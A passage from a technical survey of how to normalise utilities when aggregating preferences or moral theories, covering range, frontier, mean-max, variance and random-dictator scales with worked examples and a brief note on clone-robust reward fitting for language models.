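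It might look as if the range got in through the definition, since the rates are in units of a person's best option over her worst. But we can express any planner's choices in these units. A planner who scaled by the standard deviation would also reveal rates, and they would break the invariance condition. Over just a, b and c, Ann's standard deviation rises from about 0.41 to 0.47 when b moves from halfway up her scale to the top, so her weight would fall by about 13%. (This calculation is the text's own.)

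The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. It also excludes some combinations of preferences, though it covers others arbitrarily close to each of them. Whether a similarly natural set of axioms works for all combinations is an open question. Börgers and Choo say their result is about what a planner's choices reveal, not whether she ought to choose this way. Anyone who wants to use it to argue for scaling by the range has to defend the axioms separately.

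Dhillon (1998) had earlier tried to avoid continuity by using a condition on groups. It requires that if we combine the preferences within each subgroup and then combine the subgroups, we get the same social preference as when we combine everyone at once. Börgers and Choo found errors in both the statement and the proof of her main result and published a counterexample. They don't know whether the result can be repaired.

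### People who disagree about probabilities

So far everyone has agreed about the chances in each lottery. Brandl drops this assumption, which makes unanimity a less reliable guide. His example has two states of the world. The act f yields outcome a in the first state and b in the second, and g yields c in both.

| | Probability of first state | a | b | c | Value of f | Value of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
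| Person 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Person 2 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Person 1 is indifferent between f and g, and Person 2 prefers f, so f ranks higher by unanimity. But Person 1 values f highly because she expects a, and Person 2 because he expects b. At least one of them is badly wrong about the probabilities. If both thought the states equally likely, both would prefer g.

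Philippe Mongin had proved that if we insist on unanimity even in such cases, society has to adopt one person's preferences unless everyone shares the same beliefs or the same utilities. Brandl applies his monotonicity condition only where differences in belief are irrelevant. Together with a version of independence of redundant alternatives and four milder conditions, it leaves only one method, which is to average everyone's probabilities and add up their utilities after scaling each from 0 to 1. In the example, the averaged probabilities are 50% each, so f is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and g is worth 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 (the text's own calculation). Society therefore chooses g, even though neither person prefers it.

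### Arrow's dreadful option

Long before these theorems, Arrow had considered adding up utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and called the method "extremely unsatisfactory". His complaint was that an option nobody would choose can change the result. We can see this by adding an option D to the running example, worth 0 to U1 and −3 to U2. (The calculations on this example are the text's own.)

| Option | U1 | U2 | Score without D | Score with D |
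|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −3 | – | −0.375 |

A is better than D on both functions, so D cannot win. But D widens the range of U2 from 1 to 4, which cuts the normalised gap between B and A on that function to a quarter. A now wins, and would keep winning unless the weight of U2 rose above 0.8. A supporter of A who understood the method could therefore make A win just by getting D onto the agenda.

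Independence of redundant alternatives doesn't prevent this problem, because D isn't redundant: no lottery over A, B and C gives U2 less than 0. The problem comes from options that are much worse for some people than for others. An option with a utility of, say, −3 under both functions would widen both ranges to 4 and preserve the tie.

Dhillon and Mertens avoid the problem by assuming that the list of options already contains everyone's best and worst possible options, so proposing a new option cannot widen anyone's range. They also open their paper by quoting a defence of the dependence on other options. The argument is that if comparisons between people have to rest on their preferences alone, then evidence that Ann wants x over y more strongly than Bob wants y over x must come from how they compare x and y with other options.

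That reply is correct, but it only replaces a dispute about the agenda with a dispute about the complete list. A wins if D belongs on that list and ties with B if it doesn't. Utilities over the complete list may also have no finite range. Total utilitarianism puts no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, so its range over all conceivable outcomes would be infinite.

In some problems, the subject matter determines the best and worst options. Uzi Segal (2000), in *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad*, considered dividing a fixed stock of goods, with the option of leaving it undivided. If people care only about their own shares, each person's best option is to get everything and the worst is to get nothing. Suppose that giving everything to Ann is as good for society as giving everything to Bob. Ann's weight times her range must then equal Bob's weight times his, so each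 person's weight is inversely proportional to their range. Edi Karni (1998) also arrived at the 0-to-1 scale, by comparing allocations that can give each person a different lottery and imposing an axiom of impartiality. Neither argument settles what a committee should do about D.

### Measuring the range over the Pareto frontier

In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) answer Arrow by dividing each person's utility by its range over the Pareto frontier only. The frontier consists of the options and lotteries for which no alternative makes one person better off without making another worse off. They ignore options outside the frontier because nobody would need to consider them.

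In the running example, the frontier consists of A, B and the lotteries between them. Both utility functions range from 0 to 1 on the frontier, so both scales are 1 and the tie remains when D is added. Adding a copy of A also changes nothing, because it doesn't affect which combinations of utilities are possible.

Gonczarowski and Segev measure how inefficient each option is. An option's inefficiency is the highest average scaled utility that any option achieves, minus the option's own average. In the example, A and B have an inefficiency of 0, C has 0.5 and D has 2. The earlier theorems about relative utilitarianism determine only the ranking of options, and many different measures produce the same ranking. Gonczarowski and Segev's six axioms also determine the numbers, up to a positive constant that must be the same for every society and every set of options. The table lists each axiom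 with a measure that violates only that axiom.

| Axiom | What it requires | Measure that violates only this axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto monotonicity | An option that everyone finds at least as good is no more inefficient, and less so if someone prefers it | 0 for every option |
| Anonymity | Renumbering the people changes nothing | One that halves the weight from each person to the next |
| Expected inefficiency | A lottery's inefficiency is the average over its outcomes | One based on squared losses |
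| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Removing options leaves the differences between the others alone, if each person's best option and lowest point on the frontier stay equally good for her | Inefficiency times the product of the distinct prime factors of the number of options |
| Population-size stability | Placing identical, separate societies side by side leaves the differences alone | Inefficiency times 2^n for n people |
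| Feasibility | Some option or lottery has an inefficiency of 0 | Inefficiency plus 1 |

The proof adds the axioms in stages. Expected inefficiency makes the measure a weighted sum of utilities plus a constant, Pareto monotonicity gives the weights the right sign, and feasibility fixes the constant. Independence then determines how the weights depend on the frontier. For each number of people, Gonczarowski and Segev construct one standard set of options. Everyone's utilities in any other set can be rescaled so that the two sets share the same best values and the same lowest frontier values. The standard set is built so that the two can then be merged without changing those values. Removing either set from the merged one doesn't change the differences in the measure between the remaining options, so the weights in every rescaled set must match those in the standard one. Anonymity makes the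 weights equal across people, and population-size stability makes them comparable between small and large societies.

This scale differs from the ordinary range in its independence axiom, which requires each person's lowest point on the frontier to stay equally good. If we require this of her worst option overall instead, the same kind of proof leads to relative utilitarianism. The choice between the two scales therefore depends on whether society should use information about options that are worse for everyone.

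Arguably they do. Suppose, in a variant of the running example that is this text's own, that B is worth 0.03 to U2, while A and C are still worth 0 and D is still worth −3. The frontier still runs from A to B, so U2's scale is 0.03, and A and B tie. But the person behind U2 cares a hundred times as much about avoiding D as about getting B over A. Ignoring D discards this evidence that her preference for B is slight, and makes that preference count as much as the other person's preference for A. Scaling by the range over all the options, which is 3.03, gives B a score of about 0.005 against 0.5 for A.

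If B's value falls to 0, the frontier shrinks to A alone, and both functions are constant along it. The method would then have to divide by zero, so Gonczarowski and Segev restrict their theorem to situations in which nobody is indifferent along the whole frontier. They reason that someone who is indifferent along it has no real part in the conflict over who gets what. That seems right for any one such person, but excluding these cases also means that a tiny change in someone's preferences can take her from full influence to none.

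The frontier scale depends on all the functions, so adding one can change it. Suppose B is again worth 1 to U2, and we add a third function to the running example that values D at 1 and everything else at 0. It gets a weight of 0.001, and the other two split the rest evenly. D is now the best option for one of the functions, so it belongs to the frontier, and U2's range is 4 again. A scores about 0.5 and B about 0.125. This may be acceptable for a group of people with equal weights, because somebody wants D. It is harder to accept for a chooser with a 0.1% credence in a strange moral theory. Arrow's problem returns in full for any credence above zero.

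Fixing the numbers allows comparisons between different problems, which rankings alone don't. Gonczarowski and Segev apply this to random serial dictatorship, a method for giving n objects to n people without money. The people are put in random order, and each takes her favourite remaining object. They show that the method's inefficiency per person is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69. Any method that uses only people's rankings of the objects has an inefficiency of at least 1/2 − 1/n in some problem, so no such method can have a worst case below about 72% of random serial dictatorship's.

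### A lie to a murderer

Arrow's objection is about the end points of the range, while MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord object that range normalisation depends only on those end points. They contrast theories on which nearly all options fall into two classes, such as permissible and forbidden, with theories on which most options are similar and a few are extremely good or bad. Suppose there are 100 options. One theory puts half of them at 1 and half at 0, and another puts one at 1, one at 0 and the other 98 at 0.5. Range normalisation gives both theories the same scale, but if we pick two options at random, the expected difference between them is about 25 times as large on the two-class theory (the numbers are this report's own).

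MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main example is about Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism with limits on value. The best possible outcome on the utilitarian theory is ten billion happy lives, and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, telling the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. She should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%, which they find incredible.

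We can check the size of the effect by supposing that her family has four members and that a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. The utilitarian range is then 20 billion lives, and saving four of them is worth 0.99 × 4/20,000,000,000, or about 2 × 10^−10. Avoiding the lie is worth 0.01. The absolutist consideration is about 50 million times as large. (This calculation and the variations on it below are the text's own.)

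The result depends on taking the range over every outcome the theories can describe. Ted Lockhart, who proposed the rule for moral theories, intended the range to cover only the options in each situation. Sophie has two options, and each theory scores one at 1 and the other at 0. Overall, lying scores 0.99 and telling the truth scores 0.01, so she should lie. But she would get the same scores if the lie only spared a friend slight embarrassment, because this version can't represent one decision as more important than another. It can also lead to cycles.

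Suppose instead that Sophie uses a broad scale, averaging the range over the decisions she might face. Lying is always an option for her, and her decisions typically affect about ten lives. The utilitarian scale is then 10. Saving her family is worth 0.99 × 4/10, or about 0.4, so she should lie. If we add a one-in-a-million chance of facing a decision about the full 20 billion lives, the average range rises to about 20,000 lives. Saving her family is then worth only 0.0002, so she should tell the truth. Her choice at the door therefore depends on how likely she once thought it was that she would face a decision about all 20 billion lives.

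The frontier scale doesn't solve the problem. If we measure it over all conceivable outcomes, an outcome with ten billion happy lives and no lies is best on both theories, so the frontier contains only outcomes that both theories rank as equally good. Gonczarowski and Segev exclude this case. If we measure it over the two options at the door, it matches Lockhart's rule. It also produces the same cycle among V1, V2 and V3, because both options in each pair are on the frontier.

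The Sophie case is strong evidence against a range that covers every conceivable outcome. The accompanying diagnosis, that two-class theories get too much influence, is harder to act on. Whether a theory puts most options at its two extremes depends on how we count options, so a scale that corrects for this must rely on some way of counting them, and copying an option changes the count. Range normalisation doesn't depend on how many options there are at each level, so it keeps A and B tied when the clerk lists A twice, but it also can't give the two-class theory a larger scale.

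## Scaling by the average or the spread

To give the two-class theory a larger scale than the theory with a few extremes, a normalisation has to use the utilities between best and worst. One way is to start from the average. Write m for the average of a utility function over the n options, so that m = (1/n) Σ U(x). For now, every option on the list counts equally. (Worked numbers below that come with no source are the text's own.)

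### Distance from the average

Mean-max normalisation divides each function by the distance from its average up to its highest value:

s = max U − m.

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested scaling by the difference between the best value and the average, though only to make a point against Lockhart's range rule. He asked why anyone should equalise the best and worst values rather than, say, the average and the best. In the running example, U1 = (1, 0, 0) and U2 = (0, 1, 0) both have an average of 1/3, so both scales are 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

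Suppose an agent doesn't know her own utility function and has no reason to think that any option would suit her better than another. She can expect the average utility m whichever option she picks, but she would get the maximum if she knew her utility function. The distance max U − m is therefore the most utility she would give up to find out what she wants. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, an online post, describes the same quantity as the most she would give up to take over from a process that picks options at random. (One reader of the post explained that giving up utility here means accepting some loss outside the decision.) *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on joint work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, presents mean-max as the scale with the most appealing meaning, because an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best.

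Mean-min normalisation sets the scale to the average utility minus the lowest, s = m − min U. This is how much utility the agent would gain if a random process chose her option instead of an enemy who would pick the worst one for her. There is no clear reason why this gain should be the same for everyone.

Unit-sum normalisation sets each function's worst option to 0 and makes its utilities add up to 1. Its scale is

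s = Σ (U(x) − min U) = n(m − min U).

Since n is the same for every function, unit-sum and mean-min always lead to the same choice. Unit-sum was one of the alternatives Sen had in mind when he criticised the 0-to-1 scale.

None of these three methods satisfies reflection. The mean-max scale is 2/3 for U1 and 1/3 for its reverse, (0, 1, 1), so at equal weights the wish to avoid A counts twice as much as the wish for A. Someone who only wants to avoid A has less to gain over a random pick, and dividing by that smaller gain gives her preference more weight. Mean-min has the opposite bias.

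*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* contrasts "top-heavy" theories, on which most options are close to the best and a few are far worse, with "bottom-heavy" theories, on which most options are close to the worst and a few are far better. If a top-heavy theory values 99 options at 1 and one at 0, its mean-max scale, the gap between the mean and the maximum, is 0.01. If a bottom-heavy theory values 99 options at 0 and one at 1, its scale is 0.99, so mean-max normalisation gives the top-heavy theory 99 times as much influence. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject mean-max and mean-min because they see no case for treating rare, extremely good options differently from rare, extremely bad ones.

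A defender of mean-max could reply that agents aim for their best option, so what matters is how much they gain by getting it instead of a random pick. That explains why we might want to measure this gain, but not why we should make it equal for everyone. If anything, a person whom nearly any option would satisfy seems to have less at stake.

### Measures of spread

The other three methods measure how far apart the utilities are. Variance normalisation gives every function the same variance, so its scale is the standard deviation:

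s = √[(1/n) Σ (U(x) − m)²].

(Dividing by the variance itself wouldn't remove the arbitrary unit, because multiplying U by a multiplies its variance by a².) Mean-difference normalisation uses the average gap between two options drawn at random, where the same option may come up twice:

s = (1/n²) Σ Σ |U(x) − U(y)|.

The last method uses the average distance from the median, the middle value when we put the utilities in order:

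s = (1/n) Σ |U(x) − median U|.

The mean difference can also be interpreted as the average amount the agent would pay to get the better of two randomly drawn options instead of the worse one. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* finds no such interpretation for the variance, which depends on squared utilities. Normalising by the variance gives what statisticians call a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the average. They often use z-scores to compare quantities that have no common unit.

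All three measures satisfy reflection, because turning a function upside down doesn't change the size of the gaps between options. They also distinguish between the two 100-option theories in the discussion of the range. For the theory with 50 options at 1 and 50 at 0, all three measures equal 0.5. For the theory with one option at 1, one at 0 and 98 at 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.07, the mean difference about 0.02 and the median measure 0.01. After scaling, the step from worst to best counts about 7, 25 or 50 times as much, respectively, on the second theory as on the first. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think all three measures improve on the range in cases like this, but say that intuition doesn't clearly favour one over the others.

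### What the copied option does

When the clerk lists A twice, U1 becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and U2 becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The table gives the scaled value, 1/s, of each function's highest-valued option. The weights are equal, so the option with the larger scaled value is chosen.

| Method | Both favourites, before | A on U1, after | B on U2, after | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-max | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 | A |
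| Mean-min | 3 | 2 | 4 | B |
| Unit-sum | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Variance | 2.12 | 2 | 2.31 | B |
| Mean difference | 2.25 | 2 | 2.67 | B |

The copy moves U1's average closer to its maximum, which shrinks its mean-max scale and increases its influence. The reverse happens to U2. Mean-min scaling instead reduces U1's influence and increases U2's, because the average is now further from the minimum for U1 and closer to it for U2. Unit-sum scaling has the same effect as mean-min, because U1's total is now divided between two good options.

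The spread measures depend on how evenly a function divides the options. If a share q of them is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the variance is q(1 − q) and the mean difference is 2q(1 − q). Both are largest at q = 1/2. The copy moves U1 from 1/3 up to 1/2, where the spread is greatest, and moves U2 from 1/3 down to 1/4. U1's scale therefore grows and U2's shrinks. (The median measure also makes B win, by 4 to 2.)

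The methods differ more in how far a clerk could shift the result by listing A repeatedly. If A appears k times, mean-max puts A ahead by a factor of (k + 1)/2, and mean-min puts B ahead by a factor of k. With 100 listings, these factors are about 50 and 100. Under variance, B's lead is √(2k/(k + 1)), which never exceeds √2, and under the mean difference it stays below 2. Repeating A can therefore decide a close contest under the spread measures but can't overturn a large difference in weights. The methods also create strange incentives, because A's supporters would want to propose A repeatedly under mean-max, but B's supporters would want to do so under the other methods.

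None of these methods solves Arrow's problem of the dreadful option, either. When D, an option worth 0 to U1 and −3 to U2, replaces the copy, A beats B by a factor of 2 under mean-max, about 3.5 under variance, 4 under the mean difference and 10 under mean-min, compared with 4 under the range.

### Equal distance from indifference

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue for variance by trying to define "equal say" precisely. A theory that is indifferent, giving every option the same value, has no say in the choice. So perhaps a theory has more say the further it is from indifference, and giving theories equal say means placing them at equal distances from it. They compare this to starting every theory at indifference and giving each the same amount of credit to spend on moving options up or down.

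The distance can be measured by treating a utility function on n options as a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each option. The functions that value all options equally form a straight line through (0, 0, …, 0) and (1, 1, …, 1). The nearest point to U on this line has every coordinate equal to m, the average of U's values, because the differences U(x) − m add up to zero, which makes the path from that point to U perpendicular to the line. The Euclidean length of the path is √Σ (U(x) − m)², which is the standard deviation times √n. Since √n is the same for every function on the n options, equal distances mean equal variances.

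But there are other ways to measure distance. City-block distance adds up the differences along each coordinate. The nearest indifferent function is then at the median, because raising the level shortens the total distance as long as more utilities lie above it than below. Normalising to equal city-block distances therefore gives the median measure. Maximum distance counts only the largest difference along any coordinate. The nearest indifferent function is then halfway between the highest and lowest utilities, at a distance of half the range, so normalising to equal maximum distances gives range normalisation again. The table shows how the copy of A affects each distance.

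| Distance | U1 and U2, before | U1, after | U2, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.82 | 1 | 0.87 |
| City-block | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A cloned option repeats a coordinate. City-block distance then adds the repeated difference a second time, and Euclidean distance adds its square a second time. Maximum distance doesn't change, because repeating a number doesn't change which number is largest. All three belong to a family of distances in which we raise each difference to a power r, add the results and take the r-th root. A difference that appears k times counts as k^(1/r) times its size, and this factor reaches 1 only in the limit, at the maximum distance.

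So the distance argument doesn't favour variance until someone has chosen a distance, and MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that the Euclidean one isn't obviously correct. They claim only that some natural distance should be used, which excludes mean-max and mean-min. They point out in favour of the Euclidean distance that only it treats all directions in the space alike, so rotating the space leaves distances unchanged. That is a good reason in physics, where the axes are arbitrary, but here each axis is an option. A rotation would replace the utility of A with a mixture of the utilities of A, B and C, possibly with negative weights. I don't see why a fair scale should have to treat such a mixture like the utility of a single option.

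### Equal voting power

Their second argument uses a measure of power from voting theory. A voter's power is the probability that her vote decides the election when all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. The corresponding measure for a theory is how much a tiny increase in its share of credence could change the choice.

Suppose we know nothing about how a chooser has divided her credence, so we treat her overall scores for the options as random. We then move a tiny share ε of her credence to a theory T that prefers A to B. This reverses the order of A and B only if B was ahead by less than about ε(T(A) − T(B)), and the probability of that is proportional to T(A) − T(B). The sum of these probabilities over all pairs of options is proportional to T's mean difference. So if theories should have the same chance of changing the choice, we have to equalise their mean differences.

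But changing a decision about a pinprick matters much less to a utilitarian than changing a decision about a million lives. So MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to multiply each probability by T's gain from the change, which is again T(A) − T(B). The total now depends on the squared gaps, and the average squared gap between two options is twice the variance. They require each theory's gains to be measured in the same unit that the chooser uses for that theory when making the choice. Only variance normalisation then gives every theory the same expected gain.

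Variance is thus the only scale that both arguments can support, so they tentatively conclude that it is the best. The second argument is stronger, because we evaluate any gamble by multiplying a probability by what is at stake, whereas the Euclidean distance has no such motivation.

It doesn't, however, justify counting a copy. After the clerk's mistake, U1 has a gap in four of the six pairs of options and U2 in only three, but these counts overstate U1's chances to be decisive because they include the same contest more than once. A and A′ have the same score whatever the credences are, so any change that lifts A above B also lifts A′ above B. The proof excludes this situation by assuming that the scores can take nearly every combination of values. A chooser who knows that A′ is a clone knows that this assumption is false. If she counts each contest once, she is back to A, B and C, and the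 tie remains.

### Reporting preferences honestly

The same calculation gives variance normalisation another advantage when people report their own utilities. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that the method resists strategic lying when the people reporting one utility function don't know what the others will be.

Suppose Ann values A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0, and every pair of options is equally likely to be almost tied. The gap she reports between two options determines how likely she is to change the result, and the true gap determines what she gains. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to the covariance between her scaled report and her true utilities. Among all reports with the same standard deviation, the covariance is largest when the report is proportional to the truth, so Ann has no reason to lie under variance normalisation. If she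 reports (1, 1, 0), the covariance falls from 0.41 to 0.38. Under range normalisation, the same lie raises it from 0.169 to 0.178, so she gains by exaggerating how much she values B.

This result depends on people sharing the beliefs about likely contests that are built into the scale. The voting theorist Jameson Quinn has warned privately that they rarely do, and that variance normalisation then encourages particularly bad strategic voting. A variation on the example supports him. Suppose Ann learns that only A and B have a real chance. Under variance normalisation, she maximises the gap between them by reporting (1, 0, 0.5), which raises it from 0.97 to 2.45 but puts C above B, although she prefers B. Under range normalisation, she can maximise the gap by reporting (1, 0, 0), which doesn't reverse any of her preferences. If many voters score their main rival below an option they like even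 less, that option might win.

Quinn also objected that resistance to lying isn't the final test of a voting method, which should be how good its results are.

### Worlds that differ only in irrelevant ways

Variance and the mean difference fail to combine indistinguishable worlds. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats this more general objection as a big worry.

This failure can change the choice. Suppose there are two worlds, each with probability 1/2, and the chooser learns which one she is in before she acts. She picks A or B in world 1, and X or Y in world 0. The weights are 0.4 for U1 and 0.6 for U2.

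| | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

She has four policies, one for each combination of choices in worlds 1 and 0. The expected utilities of these policies have a standard deviation of 0.25 under U1 and 0.354 under U2. The influences p_i/s_i are 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 and 0.6/0.354 = 1.7, so in world 1 she picks B.

Now suppose she also sees a fair coin land in world 1, and neither function depends on the coin. She then has eight policies, because she could, for example, pick A on heads and B on tails. The standard deviations fall to 0.177 and 0.306, and the influences become 2.26 and 1.96. She now picks A whichever way the coin lands.

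This happens because a random policy picks independently in each world. The variance over policies is the sum of r²v, where r is a world's probability and v is the variance within that world. Splitting a world in half reduces its contribution from r²v to 2(r/2)²v, which is half as much. U1 depends on the policy's pick only in the world that the coin splits, so its scale shrinks by a factor of √2. U2 also depends on the pick in world 0, which the coin doesn't split, so its scale shrinks by less. With 100 equally likely colours of ink in place of the coin, U2's scale would be about ten times U1's, and A would win if U1's weight were above 0.09.

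The mean difference fails in the same way. U2's scale is 1.5 times U1's without the coin and 1.83 times U1's with it, which turns a tie into a win for A at these weights. Mean-max and mean-min pass, as the range does, because the average over policies is also a sum that weights each world by r rather than r². Under all three, U2's scale is twice U1's with or without the coin.

*intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* also states a weaker requirement, without world 0. Variance meets it, since splitting the only world divides every scale by √2. The mean difference fails even this requirement, because splitting a single world containing (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 0) reduces the first function's scale by 25% and the second's by about 19%.

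This failure comes from treating whole policies as the options, so defenders of variance can reply with the broad version, which averages the variance over decisions. In the example, this average is the sum of rv, 1/8 for U1 and 1/4 for U2. Splitting world 1 replaces one term with two halves of it, which leaves the sum unchanged, so she picks B with or without the coin. The objection is therefore decisive against variance over policies but doesn't apply to variance averaged over decisions. Clones remain a problem for both, since adding a copy of A to a single decision still changes the variance there.

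### Giving the options weights

The usual reply to the problem of clones is to give each option x a weight μ(x), with the weights adding up to 1, and to use weighted averages in all the formulas instead of counting options. These weights are called a measure over the options. In the running example, A, B and C each have a weight of 1/3. If A and A′ split A's weight equally, each gets 1/6. The average of U1 is then 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, as before, and its variance is still 2/9. Nothing changes for U2 either, and the tie returns under every method in this section.

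MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord take the measure from the chooser's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before having any evidence. A measure based on her current probabilities would change as she learned and acted. She might then choose an option knowing that, once she had chosen it, her new scales would make her wish she had chosen another. They admit that hardly anyone could calculate the variance over a fundamental prior, but reply that they are describing which choice is correct and that a usable procedure for finding it is a separate matter.

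A prior also seems to handle the clerk's mistake well. Writing a proposition down twice doesn't make it more probable, so A should have the same total weight under two reference numbers as under one. But this works only if the prior isn't derived from the list. A chooser who has no view about the options might well give equal probability to every item she can think of, and duplicates would then count twice again. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's proofs treat the options within each decision symmetrically, so they don't cover splitting one weight between two options.

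Someone therefore has to decide which options are the same. Suppose A is a proposal to build a library, and A″ is a proposal to build the same library on the plot next door. If we count them as one option, A and B tie under variance. If we count them as two, B wins. We could also give A and A″ a combined weight between 1/3 and 1/2, but B wins at any weight above 1/3. We can't determine the right weight from either person's utilities.

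More generally, the choice of measure can determine the result by itself. With weights a for A and b for B, the variances are a(1 − a) and b(1 − b). When a and b are both below 1/2, variance gives more influence to the person whose favourite has the lower weight. If a is 0.01 and b is 0.3, the person who wants A has 4.6 times the influence of the person who wants B. The rationale is that someone whose favourite rarely comes up needs more influence on those occasions if everyone is to have an equal say overall. But an error in a small prior probability can then have a large effect.

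However, a measure lets us give remote possibilities less weight. If D has a weight of only 0.01 and A, B and C share the rest equally, U2's standard deviation is about 1.2 times U1's, but its range is still four times U1's. This protection is limited because an option's effect on the variance grows with the square of its distance from the average. If one option in a million involved ten billion lives and the rest about ten, the utilitarian standard deviation would be about ten million lives, and Sophie would still have to tell the murderer the truth.

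A measure is also harder to justify for a group than for a single chooser, since people have different priors. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that a group whose members disagree about probabilities can't in general have coherent preferences that respect unanimity, so anyone who combines utilities has to choose one set of probabilities anyway. This is a fair point, but a group can often agree about the probabilities that matter for its decision without agreeing about how likely every option was to arise.

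In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) derive such weights from distances between options. In training language models, people compare pairs of answers and a program fits a score, called a reward, that predicts which answers they prefer. The standard fit ranks answers by their average rate of winning, much as the Borda rule does, so near-duplicates can change the scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang instead weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer on the list. For answers at three corners of a square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer close to the last corner reduces that corner's weight to 0.025, while the other two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. They prove that a new answer changes the rewards as little as we like if it is close enough to an existing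 one, provided that people value nearby answers almost equally. The proof assumes comparisons between every pair of answers, which real data sets may not contain. They also ran a single small, artificial trial with descriptions of Paris, using a language model to stand in for people with different tastes. Adding near-copies moved the highest reward from romance to art under the standard fit but made little difference under the weighted one.

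We could apply the same idea to normalisation by plotting each option at the point given by its utilities. In the running example, A, B and C sit at three corners of a square, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A and B get weights of 0.375 each, C gets 0.25, and A ties with B under variance. Exact copies share a weight, and near-copies almost do, so the weights don't jump when a near-copy becomes exact. But measuring distances between the points requires knowing how long a unit of U1 is compared with a unit of U2, which is what the normalisation was meant to determine. We could set those lengths using the range, but then D would distort the square. A reader of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed a measure that needs no distances and weights each option by the probability that a randomly chosen theory would pick it.

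## The random-dictator baseline

The probability that a randomly chosen theory would pick an option comes from a voting rule called random dictatorship. The rule draws one utility function, each with a probability equal to its weight, and carries out that function's favourite option. In the running example, it gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each and never chooses C. We can use this lottery to make decisions, or we can use it only as a baseline for setting scales. (As before, worked numbers that come with no source are the text's own.)

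### Choosing a dictator by lot

An ordinary dictatorship ignores everyone except one person. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) defends the random version as fair because everyone has a chance of getting her way, and because each member will eventually get to decide if the group keeps repeating the draw. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, accept that lotteries would be highly controversial in a presidential election, but think they suit small, frequent decisions, such as where colleagues should have lunch.

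Nobody gains by lying under a random dictatorship, either. Ann's report matters only if she is drawn as dictator, and then she gets whatever she named, so she should name what she most wants.

In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard studied rules that turn voters' rankings into a lottery. He showed that any such rule that never rewards a false ranking amounts to a random draw from simpler rules, each of which either consults a single voter or only ever chooses between two fixed options.

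Suppose there are at least three options, and we also require that the rule never choose an option if everyone prefers some other one. This excludes the rules that choose between two fixed options, since everyone might prefer a third. A rule that depends only on Ann's preferences must choose x when everyone likes x best. Since the other voters' preferences don't affect the choice, the rule must always choose Ann's favourite. This leaves only random dictatorships, a corollary that Brandl and colleagues credit to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein.

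*Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty* proposes the same rule for a person who is unsure between moral theories. In its example, Kantian ethics gets a credence of 1%, average utilitarianism gets 30.42%, and total utilitarianism gets the rest. The person lays these shares end to end from 0 to 100 and draws a random number in that range. If she draws 31, she follows average utilitarianism, whose share runs from 1 to 31.42.

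This would limit the absolutist theory's influence over Sophie, who would tell the murderer the truth only one time in a hundred. But she would also have a 1% chance of telling the truth if the lie only spared a friend slight embarrassment, because the odds don't depend on the stakes. If she drew again for every decision, she might start a project under one theory and abandon it under the next, which could be worse on both theories than sticking with either.

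Random dictatorship can also rule out compromises. In the first example, Ann valued A, B and C at 1, 0.6 and 0, and Bob valued them at 0, 0.6 and 1. The draw gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so both would prefer to have B for certain. But B is nobody's favourite, so the rule never picks it. The rule never picks an option that is worse for everyone than another option, but the lottery as a whole can be worse for everyone than getting a particular option for certain.

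### Merging electorates and cloning candidates

Random dictatorship handles clones better than most voting rules do. Brandl and Brandt prove that no rule without lotteries can satisfy both population-consistency (keeping a choice that two merging electorates share) and cloning-consistency (being independent of clones). For rules that use lotteries, cloning-consistency requires that adding clones of one candidate leave every other candidate's probability unchanged.

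Random dictatorship satisfies both conditions. Each candidate's probability is the share of voters who rank that candidate first. If these shares are the same in two electorates, they are the same in the combined one. If we add a clone of candidate b, some voters who ranked b first may now rank the clone first, but nobody else's first choice changes.

A stronger condition, composition-consistency, also determines how clones divide their total probability. They must divide it in the proportions that the same rule would give them if they were the only candidates. Random dictatorship fails this test. Suppose six voters have these rankings:

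| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | b | b′ |
| 1 | b | b′ | a |
| 2 | b′ | b | a |

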